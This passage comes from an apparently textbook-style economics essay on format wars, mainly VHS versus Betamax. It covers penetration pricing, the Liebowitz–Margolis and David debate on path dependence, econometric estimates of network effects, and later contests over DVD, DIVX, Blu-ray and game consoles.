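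Announcing a product early can weaken a rival's installed base. People who wait for the new format don't add to the number using the old one, and they are ready to buy when the new one appears. JVC used private demonstrations to manufacturers in a similar way. Sony showed its latest recorder to seven companies in July 1976, but only Toshiba and Sanyo eventually chose Beta. The others preferred to wait for VHS, which JVC did not announce publicly until September.

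A temporary price cut has the opposite effect, because it adds users to the existing format. A cut made before a rival is established can keep the rival out permanently. Farrell and Saloner find that either tactic may be good or bad for society, depending on which format it helps.

### Paying the first buyer

The owner of a new format could solve the two users' problem with a conditional price. It might charge each of them 1 more than cost if both switch, and promise 9 to anyone who switches alone. The new format would then be worth 11 to each user whatever the other did, compared with at most 10 for the old one. Both would switch, and the owner would never have to pay the 9.

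Farrell and Klemperer write that such contracts do not seem to be common. Buyers may doubt that a new firm could afford the payments, and some people might take the money without using the product. A simpler method is penetration pricing, in which the owner sells cheaply to early buyers and recovers the loss from later ones.

In the following example, one buyer buys today and another buys later. Format A is better today, but B will improve. Each buyer gains 4 if the other chooses the same format. The table shows each format's value to the buyer minus its price, which equals its cost.

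| | First buyer | Second buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A, if only this buyer has it | 6 | 5 |
| A, if both have it | 10 | 9 |
| B, if only this buyer has it | 4 | 8 |
| B, if both have it | 8 | 12 |

If nobody owns either format, competition keeps both prices at cost. The second buyer does best by copying the first, getting 9 rather than 8 if the first chose A, and 12 rather than 5 if the first chose B. The first buyer knows this and chooses A, which gives 10 instead of 8. Together they get 19 from A, although they would have got 20 from B. The first buyer's preference decides the outcome because the second has to take the first's choice into account. Farrell and Klemperer compare this to the influence New Hampshire gains by holding an early primary.

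Now suppose that a firm owns B while any producer can sell A. If the first buyer has B, the second gets 12 from B and only 5 from A, so the owner can charge the second buyer up to 7 above cost. To make B more attractive than A to the first buyer, the owner has to sell it at just over 2 below cost. The owner earns nearly 5 in all, and B wins. Nobody could do the same for A, because competitors selling A at cost would prevent them from recovering the initial loss.

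Penetration pricing leads to the higher total in this example, but it can also establish a worse format. Suppose B does not improve and is worth only 4 to the second buyer, plus 4 if both buyers have it. Both buyers would be better off with A. But B's owner can still charge the second buyer up to 3 above cost, which covers the discount of 2 for the first. B wins again, and the total falls from 19 to 16. The second buyer bears the loss and gets 5 instead of 9.

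Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, reached these conclusions in a more general model with early and late buyers. They found that when neither technology has an owner, the one that is better today has the advantage, but when only one has an owner, that technology may win even if it is inferior. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested the model in a laboratory. Buyers behaved much as predicted, although the evidence for the model as a whole was mixed.

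### What decides who bids more

Sony and JVC each owned their format, so either could have bid for early buyers. Suppose that A in the original example also has an owner. If the first buyer chooses A, A's owner can later charge the second buyer only 1 above cost, because A would be worth 9 to that buyer and B 8. A's owner can therefore offer the first buyer a total value of up to 10 + 1 = 11. If the first buyer chooses B, B's owner can later charge the second buyer 7 above cost, so it can offer the first buyer up to 8 + 7 = 15. B's owner wins the first buyer by selling at slightly more than 3 below cost, and still earns almost 4 overall.

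This makes later quality count twice. Each extra unit of B's value to the second buyer raises what B's owner can charge by one and lowers what A's owner can charge by one. If B alone were worth 6.5 to the second buyer instead of 8, the total would be 19 with A and 18.5 with B. But B would still win, because its owner could bid 13.5 and A's owner only 12.5. Katz and Shapiro likewise found that when both technologies have owners, the one that will be better later has the advantage. In this model, the market can move to a new technology too readily.

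Other assumptions give different results. *New Network Goods* distinguishes an advantage in the product itself from a temporary one, such as a successful launch campaign. If one firm has a temporary advantage in the first period and its rival has an equal one in the second, the first firm wins.

Gandal, Greenstein and Salant (1995), in *Adoptions and Orphans in the Early Microcomputer Market*, add uncertainty about whether software will appear. Suppose software would add 10 to the value of computer system A and 8 to that of B, but has a 40 per cent chance of appearing for A and an 80 per cent chance for B. Its expected value is then 4 for A and 6.4 for B. If production costs stay the same and the systems are useful enough without software, everyone buys B immediately, at a price 2.4 above cost. If costs are about to fall sharply, less enthusiastic buyers may wait. If software then appears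 only for A, they will choose A and leave the early buyers with an abandoned system.

The firms in the videotape contest did not bid quite as these models assume. JVC's first recorder cost more than Sony's, and the most important early bids were for brands rather than households. Matsushita charged RCA $100 less per machine than Sony charged Zenith, a difference of about $5 million on RCA's first order. The lower price could have been an investment in future sales, but Matsushita may simply have had lower costs.

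JVC also gave up much of the profit that the owner of a winning format would normally earn. In 1984 it made only 17 per cent of the world's Beta and VHS recorders, and according to NYU Stern, its open licensing kept it from earning much on its investment. On its own, JVC would therefore have had less to offer early buyers. But its partners also expected to profit from VHS, and Matsushita in particular could justify spending heavily on factories because it expected to sell so many machines.

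Sony may have priced Betamax too high because it misjudged demand. When a price cut attracts new users to a network, they make the product more attractive to others, so sales eventually rise by more than the first response suggests. Farrell and Klemperer report Gabel's suggestion that Sony overlooked this effect because it did not anticipate film rental. The economist Hiroshi Ohashi later used a simulation to study how Betamax's early prices affected its chances against VHS.

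If the owners of both formats can foresee the market equally well, have enough money and can collect their later profits, the owner whose format will be worth more to later buyers, relative to its cost, will bid more. Strategy then mostly turns a product's future advantage into an early lead. Strategy has a separate influence when one owner has better foresight, more money or more willing partners. The VHS firms had at least more willing partners.

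## The view that buyers usually end up with the better technology

Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1995 that early accidents should seldom leave buyers with a worse technology if the owner of the more promising one can usually outbid its rivals. They used the videotape contest to illustrate this. They accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but doubt that people often stay with a worse technology when they know of a better one and could switch at an acceptable cost.

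### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think that writers on path dependence often conflate three claims, and that readers who accept the obvious ones therefore accept the startling one too. They separate the claims by degree.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may keep doing so for life and lose nothing. The videotape contest would be an example if VHS and Beta were practically identical and chance made VHS the standard. In that case, economists could not have predicted the winner, but nobody would be worse off.

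In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine that Beta later proved far better for picture quality and special effects, and that the first buyers had no idea it would soon offer five-hour tapes. Choosing VHS would look like a mistake in hindsight. They don't call this inefficient, because buyers did the best they could with what they knew.

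Third-degree path dependence is remediable inefficiency, in which people knew or could have known of a better, feasible alternative and still did not get it. For example, most early buyers might have preferred Beta without realising that others did too, and a slim lead for VHS could then have grown into dominance. Or everyone might know today that switching to Beta would be worth the cost, but keep VHS because everyone else has it.

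Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, because in the other cases no available arrangement would have done better. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organising a change like any other cost. If coordinating all the owners of video recorders would cost more than they would gain from switching to Beta, staying with VHS is efficient. Similarly, it makes sense for a firm to keep an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one.

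The legal scholar Mark Roe proposed a similar scale in 1996, which Liebowitz and Margolis describe in a 1998 encyclopedia entry. Roe's most serious category is a highly inefficient outcome that people cannot correct, whereas theirs is one that people could correct. In the abstract of their 1995 article, they call third-degree error "irremediable", but their argument depends on people being able to remedy it.

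They exclude claims about what a technology might have become with more investment, such as Arthur's suggestion that electric cars could have surpassed petrol cars. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove such a claim, because it depends on what engineers would have learned. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that petrol was the better choice.

### What adopters must know, and not know

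Liebowitz and Margolis direct their main theoretical criticism at Arthur's payoff table, in which identical adopters all choose technology A although B would eventually give them more. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Arthur does not specify how much of the table the adopters know. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this knowledge determines both whether A wins and whether its victory is a market failure.

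Suppose first that everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, as it would if they all shared a growing library of films. If adopters know the whole table and expect 100 people to join, they can see that they would all do better if they all chose B. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that they will choose it. That conclusion is too strong, because if everyone else chooses A, a lone adopter of B gets 4 instead of about 20. Everyone choosing A is therefore also an equilibrium, and something has to lead people to expect that others will choose B.

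They consider the necessary foresight quite ordinary. Their 1998 entry gives the examples of newlyweds who buy a dinner service for eight before they know three other couples in town, and of people who bought CD players instead of record players in the 1980s. Both examples show that buyers think ahead, but the CD player is a better comparison because a dinner service is useful whatever other people buy.

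Arthur reads the table as giving payoffs that later adoptions do not affect. On that reading, adopters who knew the figures would all want to wait. His model assumes that no one waits, but buyers of video recorders could wait.

Adopters who know only their own immediate payoffs will choose A. This is a remediable error only if someone knows, or can find out, that B is better and fails to profit from that knowledge. That person could sell the information, organise the buyers, or buy the rights to B cheaply while others undervalue it. Liebowitz and Margolis find it implausible that no one would take any of these opportunities.

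The economist Robin Cowan described a harder case in 1991. In his model, nobody knows how good either technology is until people have tried it. Each trial improves the technology and reveals something about its merits, which helps later adopters. A single adopter has little reason to take a risk for the benefit of others, so the less familiar technology may get too few trials. A planner who counted the benefits to later adopters would experiment more. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this shortage of trials would in principle be a remediable error. Someone could profit from correcting it only if they could charge later adopters for what the early trials revealed.

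Liebowitz and Margolis add in their 1998 entry that Arthur's table works only because B's payoff grows faster than A's as users join. If every new user added the same amount to both payoffs, A would always stay ahead and would be the right choice. They expect network effects to be about equally strong for two rival standards, so they think Arthur's case must be unusual.

This objection applies to the table but not to Arthur's random-walk model, in which feedback is equally strong for both technologies and adopters have different tastes. In the earlier numerical example, A suits adopters better on average, but B still wins three times in eight. Chance and differing tastes can therefore lead to a worse outcome even if neither technology improves faster.

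### How an owner can pay for a better start

Liebowitz and Margolis explain their remedy by comparing technologies to land. Suppose that firms choosing between two towns benefit from being near one another. Every firm would rather arrive late, when the town is already busy. But someone who owns the land in one town can attract the first firms with cheap long leases, roads or cash, and recover the money from the higher rents that later firms will pay. The first firm can also collect those rents itself by buying the land around its plant. A patent or copyright gives the owner of a technology the same opportunity as the landowner.

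Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that if 100 firms were expected, the owner of town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and the owner of town B up to 2,090. These figures appear to cover different numbers of firms. Liebowitz and Margolis read the table in steps, so that the first ten firms in town A get 10 each, the next ten get 11 each, and so on. Ten such groups, or 100 firms, get a total of 1,450 in A and 1,750 in B. The figure of 2,090 includes an eleventh group, which would raise A's total to 1,650.

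B still comes out ahead, but its advantage with 100 firms falls from 640 to 300. This weakens their further claim that B could win even if its owner were worse at collecting the benefits. With the corrected figures, B's owner could fail to collect up to 17 per cent of the total and still match A's owner, down from 31 per cent with their figures.

Even the corrected totals overstate what an owner could collect, because later users will pay only for B's advantage over A. Suppose anyone can sell A at cost and nobody has adopted it, so it offers each newcomer a payoff of 10. The table shows the most B's owner could charge, relative to cost. Negative numbers are subsidies.

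| Adopters | Payoff from B | Highest charge per person | Owner's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4 | −6 | −60 |
| 11–20 | 7 | −3 | −90 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 0 | −90 |
| 31–40 | 13 | 3 | −60 |
| 41–50 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 51–60 | 19 | 9 | 90 |
| 61–70 | 22 | 12 | 210 |
| 71–80 | 25 | 15 | 360 |
| 81–90 | 28 | 18 | 540 |
| 91–100 | 31 | 21 | 750 |

The owner spends 90 on the first twenty adopters and finishes 750 ahead. But it would lose 60 if only 40 people adopted, so to take that risk it must have the money and expect more than 50 people to adopt.

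The owner's profit also doesn't always show which technology is better. In a market of 60 people, B's owner would make 90 by promoting it, even though B is worth only 690 to the adopters and A would have been worth 750. B is better for the group as a whole only when there are more than 70 adopters.

If A has an owner too, the contest is closer. Suppose the owners bid for one group of ten users at a time, and neither offers more than it expects to recover later. Working backwards from the last group shows that each could offer the first group a total value of 850, including the technology's own payoff. They tie even though B is worth 300 more overall, because the owners consider only what they can collect, and competition lets later users keep part of B's advantage. With an eleventh group, B's owner wins. Ownership therefore favours the better technology most reliably when it is much better.

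The argument applies less well to technologies that nobody can own. Puffert describes a railway gauge as a technique, not a product, so nobody could subsidise the first railways to use a better gauge and then charge later ones for adopting it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a firm can often create a version that it owns, that users can agree among themselves, and that a large user may gain by switching alone. They are less optimistic outside markets, where bad governments and social institutions may last a long time because the people who would gain from a change have no enforceable way to pay for it.

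### Whether VHS was the better format

Liebowitz and Margolis hold that video-recorder buyers ended up with the better format, because the larger VHS cassette held more tape. VHS could therefore offer either a better picture for the same playing time or a longer playing time for a similar picture. Beta's smaller cassette was easier to carry.

*The VCR Story* (2016) repeats a Japanese trade paper's account of a secret meeting between the chairmen of Sony and Matsushita, late at night on the subway. Matsushita's side said it could record two hours on a cassette only a third bigger than a paperback. Sony's side would not accept a larger cassette or a slower tape. A slower tape would have made a good picture harder to achieve. The two designs reflect this disagreement, whether or not the meeting took place as described.

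Beta's reputation rests mainly on its picture quality. Liebowitz and Margolis respond with a 1989 summary by Klopfenstein, citing two technical experts who found that Beta's picture was no better than VHS's. Klopfenstein also reports four reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. VHS had the better picture in two, Beta had it in one, and the fourth found no difference.

Other evidence slightly favours Beta. Sony and JVC both claimed that their original machines had 240 lines of horizontal resolution, a measure of fine detail, and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 45 decibels. Frank Barr, who tested video products at a laboratory in Connecticut, told *The VCR Story* that Sony's best early models did slightly better than JVC's on both measures. Tape speed may help explain why the tests disagree. The Betamax ran its tape faster than VHS at its original one-hour setting but more slowly at its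 two-hour setting.

Picture quality is also only one part of good engineering. In the radio commentary *VCR* (1999), an engineer acknowledges that many people preferred Beta's picture but judges VHS the better-engineered machine.

Cusumano and colleagues found that neither format had more than a brief advantage in features, price or picture quality. That undermines the popular story that an inferior format won. It is also a problem for Liebowitz and Margolis, because a contest between two equally good formats would be a case of first-degree path dependence, in which one format won without being better.

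The disagreement depends on how important playing time was. VHS's advantage in playing time was temporary, but it was greatest between 1977 and 1979, when VHS overtook Beta. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that staying with Beta, which could record for five hours by the early 1980s, might have done little harm, but they argue that buyers did not want to wait. Even so, buyers may have chosen the format that suited them better in 1978, and positive feedback may then have kept it dominant after that advantage had gone.

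Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, notes that people buying video equipment care about picture quality, playing time, cassette size and durability. Outsiders can learn how buyers weigh these only by watching what they buy. But sales are a doubtful measure of merit when people also care what others are buying, as several American brands did after RCA chose VHS. The better evidence is RCA's household trials, which had convinced the company before VHS went on sale that two hours was the minimum playing time.

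Liebowitz and Margolis note that broadcasters settled on Beta, whose tape threading had advantages for editing and special effects. Broadcasters rarely exchanged tapes with households, so each group could choose the format that suited it. But broadcasters used Betacam, a professional format that recorded the picture differently from the home Betamax, so their choice is weak evidence about the picture households would have got from Betamax.

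A stronger part of the argument is that buyers abandoned Beta, which came first. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, where Sony had once had almost no competition. VHS also won in Japan and Europe. Liebowitz and Margolis see this as proof that markets can move to a better path, and it does refute any claim that the first technology on sale must win.

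VHS's win over Betamax is less convincing as evidence that markets can escape from an established standard. Few households owned a recorder of either kind when VHS took the lead, so few people had to give anything up. The national contests also weren't independent trials, since the same manufacturers supplied them all.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that the rival camps matched each other so closely in price and promotion that only playing time can explain the result. But Cusumano and colleagues report that Zenith was slow to match RCA's price, and the VHS camp also had larger factories and more partners. David complains that Liebowitz and Margolis ignored the study by Cusumano and colleagues and two other detailed studies of the video-recorder market.

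### David's reply

David's main objection is that Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence classify outcomes, while path dependence is a property of processes. Liebowitz and Margolis say that anything durable shows at least first-degree path dependence, including a country's stock of capital. But in the standard model of economic growth, two otherwise identical economies approach the same level of capital regardless of how much each starts with. That process is ergodic, so it isn't path dependent in David's terms.

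David also describes a path-dependent process whose outcome is efficient. Suppose people trade at whatever prices they find before the market settles. The order in which they trade affects who ends up richer, but under standard textbook conditions, trading can continue until nobody can gain without someone else losing. David therefore rejects the idea that path dependence is a theory of market failure. He writes that he took up the concept to bring history into economics, and was surprised that critics read it as an attack on free markets.

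David's second objection concerns remediability. Third-degree path dependence requires that everyone could gain from a change even after paying the full cost of arranging it. David asks why rational people would ever pass up such a gain, and says that such cases must be "as scarce as hens' teeth". If the definition makes them scarce, failing to find any is not evidence that the market works well.

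This is a strong point, but it does not fully reflect Liebowitz and Margolis's original definition, which also includes errors that people could have avoided in the past, even if nothing can be done about them now. Still, they would presumably have to explain a past failure in the same way as a present one. If people failed to avoid the error because coordination cost too much, the outcome would count as efficient under their test.

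David argues that the test also misses losses that people have partly repaired. Engineers and managers usually notice a bad choice and start working around it long before it becomes a disaster. His example is the effort to stop older software from failing in the year 2000. Economists count such work as productive investment, although some of it is the delayed cost of earlier decisions. Spectacular cases of lock-in may be hard to find partly because people keep spending money to prevent them.

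David also accuses Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out half of the test they borrowed. Oliver Williamson, the economist who proposed remediability, distinguished between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need public action. A government might still be able to correct an error that no firm can profit from correcting. David adds that such a correction may cost more than it is worth, but that this does not make it impossible.

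In 1976 MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, suggested that Sony and JVC agree on one videotape standard, but they refused. An agreement would have spared the buyers of some 26 million Beta recorders from owning an abandoned format, though it might also have weakened the rivalry that lengthened playing times and lowered prices. So even if VHS was the better format, this market may have had an inefficiency that the government could have remedied. The picture-quality tests cannot settle whether it did.

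David's last point is that neither side anticipated the importance of films and rental shops, though he accepts that the firms behind both formats acted deliberately and for profit. A format's owner will subsidise early users only to the extent that it can foresee what later users will pay. If nobody could have foreseen the rental business, Liebowitz and Margolis would call any resulting mistake second-degree, and their only disagreement with David would be over what to call it.

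### Who carries the burden of proof

Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that their test shifts the burden of proof to those who allege a market failure. They must describe a specific, feasible alternative whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it. A model showing that a market could fail is not enough. This is a reasonable demand of someone who wants a government to intervene.

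A lack of proven cases in which the worse technology won does not establish that buyers usually end up with the better one. It supports that claim only if such cases would be easy to detect, and they would often be hard to detect because few people go on developing a technology that has lost. Liebowitz and Margolis make much the same point when they dismiss claims about what electric cars might have become.

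Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism of particular cases carries more weight. Believers in lock-in chose the videotape contest and the typewriter keyboard as their best examples. If even these don't show a market stuck with a clearly worse product, readers should be less confident that such cases are common. But a few disputed examples cannot establish how often markets choose well. Arthur now says on his website only that the winner "need not be the best", which they could accept as a claim about what is possible.

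Lewin, who largely sides with Liebowitz and Margolis, thinks the two camps talk past each other because their real disagreement is about policy. He compares David to Keynesian economists, who look to governments to achieve what markets cannot. He sees Liebowitz and Margolis as unwitting members of the Austrian school, which doubts that planners would do better.

David's advice is more cautious than this comparison suggests. He wants governments to try to delay an irreversible commitment until people know more about the options, rather than pick winning technologies, and to weigh the value of that information against the drawbacks of waiting. In 1975, a delay might have given firms time to learn how much buyers valued longer recordings, but it would also have kept recorders from households that were already willing to buy a one-hour Betamax.

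## Whether network effects decided the videotape contest

Explanations of the VHS victory based on luck, strategy or merit all depend on some positive feedback, and the disagreement is partly about how much. Economists can estimate this by building a statistical model of people's purchases and recalculating sales with a weaker network effect or different conduct by the firms. Hiroshi Ohashi and Sangin Park each did this for the American market.

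### What American sales suggest

Models of this kind usually assume that each household buys whichever recorder it values most. That value depends on the price, the features, the size of the format's network, and personal tastes that economists cannot observe. Under the standard assumption about those tastes, relative sales split into two parts:

log(VHS sales / Beta sales) = VHS's network advantage + VHS's advantage in price and features.

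*Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies* (Park, 2004) covers 1981 to 1988. Depending on the year, the network advantage explained at least 70.3 to 86.8 per cent of the logarithm on the left-hand side of its equation.

Park's percentages are shares of the logarithm of the sales ratio, not of machines sold. In 1983 VHS outsold Beta in the United States by about 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. If the network advantage accounted for 70.3 per cent of that, price and features accounted for the other 0.33, and they alone would have given VHS a lead of about 1.4 to 1. At 86.8 per cent, the lead would have been about 1.2 to 1. Without its network advantage, VHS would therefore have had between 54 and 58 per cent of that year's sales instead of 75. Because Park's percentages are minimums, the gap might have been even smaller.

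This fits the finding by Cusumano and colleagues that neither format was better for long. It weakens Liebowitz and Margolis's argument less than it appears to, because VHS's advantage in playing time was greatest before Park's data begin.

Park also found that in the early 1980s the network advantage came mainly from expected growth. A recorder lasts for years, so a buyer in 1981 had reason to consider how many people would eventually own each format. By the end of that year, manufacturers had made 1.8 VHS recorders for every Beta recorder, and four years later the ratio was 4.1. A buyer who expected this change would have valued VHS as if its network were already much larger.

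It is hard to say why so many buyers would have cared which format others chose, since few owners then placed much value on pre-recorded tapes. Some may have worried about repairs or future models. But sales records do not include buyers' expectations, so economists have to infer them from a model. Their estimates can also include the effects of other things that made VHS steadily more attractive, such as the growing number of shops and brands that sold it.

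Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, likewise found that network effects played a significant role. *Case study* (2018), an anonymous blog summary of the article, adds that the effect was weak while people used recorders mainly to tape broadcasts and grew with film rental at the start of the 1980s. That timing fits the history of the rental trade better than Park's result does. Both could be right if buyers in 1981 expected a benefit that few of them yet had.

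Ohashi estimated the effect from the number of people who already owned each format. Clements and Ohashi (2004) later pointed out in *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle* that this treats an indirect network effect as if it were a direct one. The method can show that popularity attracted buyers, but not that films were the reason.

Neither economist's data cover the whole reversal, which was already under way when Ohashi's sample begins in 1978. The estimates therefore concern how VHS's lead of about 3 to 2 became a monopoly, and are little help in explaining where that lead came from. Any argument that strategy or playing time produced the early lead has to rest on other evidence.

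### Whether Sony could still have won

Ohashi used the estimated model to simulate an aggressive early introduction of Sony's recorders, and found that Beta would probably have dominated the American market in 1985. According to *Case study*, Sony sets low prices between 1978 and 1981 in this simulation and accepts losses at first to build its installed base. In reality, the contest was nearly over by 1981 or 1982. Sony's move towards more expensive models in 1983 came too late, although buyers then rated Beta's features above those of VHS.

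A low price helps a firm only if it has machines to sell. Even at full capacity, the Beta firms could not have made as many recorders as the VHS firms did in 1978. Sony would have had to cut prices and build factories before anyone knew how large the market would become.

Park (2003), in *Strategic maneuvering and standardization in the presence of network externalities*, found that Sony pushed hard to sell Betamax in 1983 and again in 1987, but each push only briefly interrupted the rise of VHS. In the simulations, however, Sony could have reversed that rise if it had pushed as aggressively from 1983 onwards as it did in 1987.

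The difference is the size of the VHS lead that Sony would have had to overcome. By the end of 1982, manufacturers had made about 11 million more VHS recorders than Beta recorders. By the end of 1986, they had made about 104 million more. Park attributes the failure of the 1987 push to an "applications barrier to entry", meaning that buyers avoid the rival format because of the films available for the leading one.

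Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, concludes from these simulations that there was no critical mass beyond which VHS was bound to win. To win, Sony needed a "critical strategic advantage", whose size depended on the gap in installed bases and on other influences on buyers' expectations.

Lock-in only rules out escape through small changes, so a claim that a market was locked in is incomplete unless it states how large a change the market could withstand. Sony's push in 1983 had no lasting effect. Park's simulated campaign was a large change sustained for years, like the advantage that removes the leader's protection in an urn model. The market was therefore locked in against the efforts Sony made, but perhaps not against every effort it could have made.

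Ohashi and Park disagree about when it became too late for Sony to recover, or at least about how much recovery would have cost after 1982. They agree that feedback was strong and that a sponsor's conduct could redirect it. This supports Cusumano and colleagues more than it supports the simplest version of Arthur's theory, because the outcome does not depend on the order in which households happened to enter the market in either simulation.

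Even if Sony could have won in these alternative histories, winning might not have been profitable. A $100 discount on every Beta recorder made in 1983 would have cost the Beta firms about $457 million, and Sony's partners would have had to share that cost or lose their customers to Sony.

The other reason concerns how the VHS firms would have responded. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, by Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, places Ohashi's and Park's articles among earlier works that either estimate demand alone or treat the supply side as static. In a static model, a firm sets its price for current profit and ignores the effect on its future network. Matsushita, which had larger factories than Sony, would almost certainly have responded if Sony had started cutting prices to gain market share. A simulation without such a response may make Sony's recovery look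 easier than it would have been.

### Why network effects are hard to measure

While film rental was growing in the 1980s, recorders were becoming much cheaper. Ohashi (2003), in *Econometric analysis of price index for home video cassette recorders*, estimated what buyers paid for individual features in order to compare the prices of machines of equal quality. The quality-adjusted price fell by 11 to 12 per cent a year between 1978 and 1987, and by about 18 per cent a year from 1982 to 1985. At the faster rate, a recorder that cost $500 would cost about $275 three years later. Falling prices would have raised sales sharply even if buyers had not cared how many other people owned a recorder.

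Comparing VHS with Beta removes part of this problem. Cheaper electronics helped both formats, so their effect on relative sales largely cancels out. But the VHS camp was gaining brands, retailers and production experience while it gained users. Unless a model measures these separately, its estimate of the network effect will include their effects too.

Gowrisankaran, Park and Rysman (2014), in *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment*, set out the difficulties more systematically. (The Park here is Minsoo Park, not Sangin Park.) They begin with the fact that a household that wants a recorder may wait to buy one because next year's will be cheaper and there will be more to watch. A static model wrongly counts that household as uninterested. They write that earlier studies of products such as video recorders typically used static demand models even though the goods were durable.

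The data also contain less information than they appear to. An economist may have monthly sales figures for hundreds of models of DVD player, but all the models play the same discs, so each month has only one figure for the number of films available. A month with 350 models therefore provides only one observation of how the number of films affects sales. Treating it as 350 observations makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

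Sales of players and the number of films available both rise as a new product spreads, so a simple comparison will find a strong correlation between them even if neither affects the other. Where they do affect each other, the influence runs both ways. If an unrelated fashion leads people to buy more players, film companies will release more discs, and an economist may conclude that the discs attracted the buyers.

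Gowrisankaran and colleagues designed a method for DVD players that addresses all of this. They used monthly data on the sales, prices and features of individual models from March 1997 to October 2006. Over that period, the number of models grew from 9 to more than 350, while the average price fell from a peak of $766 to just under $100, in 2000 dollars. They also used surveys of how many players each household owned. Among households with a player, the share with only one fell from 88 per cent in 2000 to 56 per cent in 2006, so many later sales were to households already in the network.

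The first step models households as looking ahead and deciding whether to buy now or wait. It gives each month a value that captures everything that made players in general more or less attractive that month. The second step compares these monthly values with the supply of films, using methods designed for data with trends.

The study uses box-office results to separate cause from effect. A film that does well in cinemas usually appears on disc some months later. While DVD was still a small business, its sales had little influence on which films succeeded in cinemas. So if sales of players rise four to six months after a big weekend at the box office, the extra discs are the likely reason. The method measures only the half of the feedback that runs from films to players, and not the effect of players on the supply of films.

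Ohashi and Park may be right, but any error in their estimates probably overstates the network effect, because the estimates can include the influence of other advantages that grew with the installed base. Park's figures of 70.3 and 86.8 per cent are more precise than eight years of sales in one country can support. A large network effect in the 1980s is still likely, since by mid-decade rental shops were stocking the format that most people owned.

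### Later contests over discs

DVD is a cleaner test in one respect, because a threat to the format arrived suddenly. The first players went on sale in the United States in early 1997 with a choice of 40 titles. On 8 September, Circuit City, the leading US electronics retailer, announced a rival called DIVX. A DIVX disc would cost $4 to $5 and play for 48 hours, after which the owner would have to pay again. DIVX machines could play ordinary DVDs, but DVD players could not play DIVX discs. Disney, Paramount, Universal and DreamWorks promised films for the new system.

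Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, asked whether the announcement of DIVX alone slowed sales of DVD players. They used monthly data from April 1997 to June 2000 and related sales to the price of players, the support of film studios, the season, and the share of the 100 most successful films that were available on DVD. They included a separate term for September to December 1997, when buyers had heard of DIVX but nobody had seen a working machine.

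They estimate that the announcement reduced sales by about 20 per cent in those months. Weekly figures show the same pattern. Deliveries to shops kept rising for four weeks, probably because retailers had already placed the orders, and then declined until the end of the year, when sales normally rise for Christmas. In online discussions, some people said they would wait to see which format won, and a few mentioned Betamax.

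The statistical evidence that the announcement had an effect is weaker than this account implies. If it had none, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in seven. The data cover only three Christmas seasons. One followed the announcement, and another coincided with the launch of DIVX, for which Dranove and Gandal included a separate term. That leaves 1999 as the only season for comparison that neither event affected.

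The estimated network effect is large. Each additional percentage point of the top 100 films on DVD raised sales of players by about 5 per cent, so ten more of those films would raise sales by more than 60 per cent. But the equation has no term for the general growth of a new product, and the number of films on DVD rose throughout the period. Because player sales could also affect how many films were released on DVD, Dranove and Gandal used the numbers of video recorders, CD players and camcorders in use as substitutes, which they acknowledge are imperfect. Those numbers were growing too, so some of the 5 per cent may come from the kind of coincidence between trends that Gowrisankaran and colleagues warn about.

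DIVX reached shops across the country in the autumn of 1998, and Circuit City abandoned it in June 1999. By then retailers had received at least 1.9 million DVD players, compared with at most 165,000 DIVX machines. DIVX machines could also play DVDs, but this compatibility did not save the format and may have hurt it. A film company that released a DVD could reach the owners of both machines, so it had little reason to make a DIVX disc. Of the 471 titles on DIVX, fewer than 100 were unavailable on DVD.

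The announcement's effect was temporary, and DVD sales did not jump when DIVX ended. That makes sense if most buyers had stopped taking DIVX seriously by January 1998, when Circuit City showed a prototype but admitted that a national launch was still months away. Expectations could delay purchases for a season, but they did not tip the market without an available product.

Sony won the next contest, between its Blu-ray disc and Toshiba's HD DVD. Both went on sale in 2006, HD DVD slightly earlier. Sony built a Blu-ray drive into every PlayStation 3, so people who bought the console to play games also joined the Blu-ray network. In January 2008 Warner Bros., which had been releasing films in both formats, announced that it would drop HD DVD, and Toshiba abandoned the format the following month. As with RCA's choice of VHS, one large company's decision changed what others expected, well before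 most households had bought either kind of player.

### Simulated contests between game consoles

Game consoles have given economists more evidence, because several incompatible machines compete in each generation and a new generation arrives about every five years. Clements and Ohashi studied eight consoles sold in the United States between 1994 and 2002. All eight came from Japan and were also sold there, which helped the economists separate price changes caused by costs from those caused by American demand.

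They found that the best way to attract buyers changes over a console's life. Price cuts have the most effect soon after launch, when an additional game makes little difference. Games matter more in the middle years, and by the end neither does much. When a console declines, its sales slow first and the supply of new games slows later, because publishers can keep selling to people who already own the console.

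This sequence resembles the one that *Case study* attributes to Ohashi's work on video recorders, in which early sales depended on the machine and its price, and later sales depended on what people could play. It also helps explain why Sony's simulated price cuts work so well in 1978. The two studies don't quite confirm each other independently, since Ohashi took part in both.

Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta modelled the firms as well as the buyers. They used monthly American data on Sony's PlayStation and the Nintendo 64 from September 1995 to September 2002. In their model, a household without a console decides each month whether to buy one or wait, taking account of future prices and games. Software firms offer more games for the console with more owners. Sony and Nintendo set their prices knowing that a sale today will bring more games and more buyers later.

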